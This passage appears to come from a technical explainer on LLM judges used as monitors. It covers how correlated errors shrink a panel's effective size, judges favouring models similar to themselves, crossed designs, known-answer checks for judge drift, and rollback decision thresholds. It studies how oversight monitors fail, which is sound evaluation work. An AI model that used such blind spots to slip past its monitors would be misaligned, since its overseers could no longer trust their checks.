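Zhao, Shin and colleagues' *CARE* (2026) models judges' scores as the result of separate hidden causes, which include true quality and shared biases such as a preference for long answers. Under its assumptions, the scores are enough to recover these causes but not to tell which one is quality. By default, the method for continuous scores treats the cause that explains the most shared variation as quality. Across 12 benchmarks, the two versions of the method reduced error by up to 26.8%. But the default would pick the wrong cause if a grading fault affected the scores more than quality did. For such cases, Zhao and colleagues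 suggest checking against a small set of answers that people have rated.

### How many monitors a panel is worth

Adding judges is a common precaution against one judge's mistakes. Suppose n monitors grade the same answers, each monitor's error has variance v, and any two errors have correlation r. The average of the n errors then has variance

(v / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With k independent monitors, the variance would be v / k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent monitors:

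k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five monitors with r = 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones. A hundred would be equivalent to about 1.66, and adding more could never raise that above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. r must measure the correlation between the monitors' errors, not their verdicts, because two perfect monitors would always give the same verdict.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

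Some of these errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, since the correct label was whatever most people chose. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Items that are clear to people may be hard for every model, so this result does not establish whether the errors are correlated because of difficulty or shared training.

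The evidence on whether variety among judges helps is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, with an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39, though from only two same-family pairs. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's effective number of judges to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

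The effective number describes an average, and a majority vote can do much better or worse than it suggests. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers voters who sometimes all copy one verdict and otherwise vote independently. Suppose five monitors are each wrong 10% of the time and all copy one verdict on 60% of answers. The errors of any two monitors then have a correlation of 0.6, and the majority is wrong on 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0.86% = 6.3% of answers. Suppose instead that each monitor is independently wrong 64% of the time on the hardest 15.6% of answers, and never on the rest. Each monitor's error rate and the correlations are the same as before, but the majority is wrong on 11.7% of answers, more often than a single monitor.

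The formula also does not detect a shared fault that never varies. If one prompt makes five judges score every answer a point too low, their errors may still be uncorrelated. The engineer would then count five independent monitors even though they share a fault. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula is exact for an average of raw errors only if all the monitors' errors have the same variance. A wrong answer key can also inflate r.

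### Judges that make the system's mistakes

A judge can share a cause of failure with the system it grades as well as with other judges. If the judge and the system learned the same misconception from their training data, the system gives the wrong answer and the judge accepts it, so the alarm doesn't go off. The network then has arrows from shared training to both the true state S and the alarm A.

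Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, once with multiple-choice options and once without. Nine judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without seeing an answer key. The multiple-choice results supplied each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge, which Goel and colleagues defined as

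similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If two models are each right on 60% of four-option questions, their chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² / 3 = 0.41. If they actually agree 70% of the time, their similarity is 0.49. The published measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option instead of only their top choices.

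The judges' scores correlated with similarity at 0.84 on average. Accuracy could explain much of this, because capable models resemble capable judges and also deserve higher scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). The control is imperfect, since a model may be better at free-form answers than its multiple-choice accuracy suggests, but the association held for all nine judges.

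Kim and colleagues found a related distortion when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions, a weaker model on 60% and a stronger one on 90%, and whenever a model is right, every more accurate one is too. Suppose also that when the judge and a model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. The weaker model scores 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 72% and the stronger one scores 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 86%, which shrinks the true difference of 30 points to 14. In Kim and colleagues' data, judges likewise overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

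More recent judges also make the same errors as one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to one of these judges therefore improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

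Sometimes the shared mistake is visible. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six graduate-level science questions, out of 198, on which four models from different families all gave the same answer but the answer key differed. It counted four of the six as genuine shared errors. In one case, all four models made the same assumption about how a rotating object speeds up and calculated 2,500 revolutions, but the key gave 3,536.

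### Scoring every system with every monitor

In a crossed design, every monitor scores every system on the same items. Suppose the engineer sends ordinary and hard questions to a sound server and a suspect one, and two monitors grade all the answers. They report these failure rates:

| | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound server, ordinary questions | 5% | 9% |
| Sound server, hard questions | 21% | 25% |
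| Suspect server, ordinary questions | 11% | 23% |
| Suspect server, hard questions | 27% | 39% |

The average is 12% for ordinary questions and 28% for hard ones, 15% for the sound server and 25% for the suspect one, and 16% for Monitor 1 and 24% for Monitor 2. The eight figures have a variance of 109. When a factor divides the figures into two equal groups, the variance due to that factor is the square of half the difference between the group averages. The questions therefore account for 8² = 64, the servers for 5² = 25 and the monitors for 4² = 16.

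The remaining 4 comes from an interaction between servers and monitors. Monitor 1 scores the suspect server 6 points worse than the sound one, and Monitor 2 scores it 14 points worse. Comparisons between servers are unaffected when a monitor is equally strict with all of them, but not when it is harsher on a particular server. A judge's preference for models like itself would appear in this interaction.

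Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used a crossed design with 42 systems, nine judges and three repetitions of each judgment. In a comparison of systems, the error variance is

σ²(system × item) / nᵢ + σ²(system × judge) / nⱼ + σ²(system × item × judge) / (nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(noise) / (nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

where nᵢ, nⱼ and nᵣ are the numbers of items, judges and repetitions. Adding items shrinks every term except the second. With a single judge, the reliability of the comparison therefore cannot exceed

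σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)]

however many items the engineer adds. If the 25 and 4 from the example held across all servers and monitors of interest, this ceiling would be 0.86. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, Anand estimated a ceiling of 0.60 with all nine judges, one of which he had chosen for its weakness, and 0.80 with the six current ones. It rose to 0.99 when judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately, but they then favoured whichever answer came first.

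The repetitions are needed to separate noise from the three-way interaction. They also exposed a fault in Anand's own equipment. In 99.8% of the cases he meant to repeat, the software between him and the judges returned a stored copy of the first reply, which would have made every judge appear perfectly consistent.

### Answers with known verdicts

Crossing the monitors does not reveal a fault that they all share. If both monitors extract answers with the same program, and it misreads some answers in the suspect server's format, both will report too many failures there, and the calculation will attribute the extra failures to the server. The engineer therefore also needs to test the monitors on answers that she already knows to be right or wrong, written in each server's format. If both monitors reject 2% of correct answers in the sound server's format and 12% in the suspect server's, the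 shared fault explains most of the 10-point difference between the servers.

Known answers also help when a failure rate changes over time. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) set aside 200 answers with human ratings and had the current judge rescore one of them for every five new answers. A change in the product cannot affect the old answers, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. After a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. It never attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy case because the new judge was more lenient and the main alarm responded only to falling scores.

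A stricter judging prompt, which made the product look worse, was a harder test. The method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 120 on the second. In half of these runs the product had also got worse, but the method is designed to report only the judge when both alarms fire close together, so an engineer who repairs the judge still has to regrade the recent answers. Checking too rarely can make the method identify the wrong cause. With 50 known answers and one check for every 20 new answers, it identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

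The average score on known answers is not enough to check a new judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three judges score the same research proposals. The newer Mistral judge gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. Subtracting a constant can correct a judge that has become uniformly stricter, but it cannot restore distinctions the judge no longer makes. Zhang and Yang recommend using about 200 judgments on known items to check the average, the ranking and the spread before a new judge takes over. The items should resemble ordinary work, because one apparent shift towards strictness was nearly three times as large on their specially selected proposals as on the rest.

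### When to roll back

After weighing the explanations, the engineer has to decide whether to roll back the serving software that all four tasks share. Suppose a rollback costs 10, in thousands of dollars, and always removes the fault if there is one. Leaving a real fault in place costs 16. If the fault has probability p, a rollback costs 10 either way, and leaving the software alone costs 16p on average. She should roll back if

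16p > 10, or p > 10 / 16 = 0.625

Medicine has an equivalent rule for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1 / (1 + B / H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. An unnecessary rollback does 10 units of harm (H), and a necessary one saves 16 − 10 = 6 (B), so the threshold is again 1 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.625.

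The engineer who overlooked hard questions calculated a 0.98 probability of a serving fault after four alarms, and would roll back. The correct probability was 0.51, at which leaving the software alone has an expected loss of 8.1, which is 1.9 less than rolling back. The possibility of a grading fault would affect the decision similarly, because it can also lower the probability of a serving fault to about one half.

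Rollbacks do not always work, as the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI showed. If this one had an 80% chance of removing the fault, the threshold would rise to 10 / (0.8 × 16) = 0.78. Djulbegovic and colleagues also stress that the simple rule assumes costs that do not change with the probability of disease. If four alarms indicate a more severe fault than two do, the engineer should set the cost of leaving the fault in place higher than 16 after four alarms, which lowers the threshold.

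### When to test first

A diagnostic test is worth running only if its result could change the decision and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one.

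Suppose a test of the serving software costs 1, detects a fault 90% of the time and clears sound software 90% of the time. If the engineer rolls back only after a positive result, her expected cost is

1 + p × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 16) + (1 − p) × 0.1 × 10 = 2 + 9.6p

This is less than 16p when p is above 0.31, and less than 10 when p is below 0.83, so she should test first when p is between those values. At 0.51, testing lowers her expected cost from 8.1 to 6.9. The mistaken 0.98 would lead her to skip the test and roll back unnecessarily. If the same test cost 3 or more, it would never be worth running.

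Checking whether the day's questions were hard would be even more useful. After four alarms, the probability of a serving fault is 0.998 if the questions were ordinary and 0.09 if they were hard, so she would roll back only if they were ordinary. Her expected cost would be 5.4 plus the cost of the check, so the check is worth up to 2.7.

These savings disappear if the test shares the fault that set off the alarms. If she reruns the tasks with the same faulty judge, it will again reject correct answers, and the rerun might clear sound software only 10% of the time instead of 90%. Her expected cost would then be 10 + 1.6p, which is more than the cost of an immediate rollback for any p above zero. She should therefore first test the judge on answers she already knows to be right or wrong.
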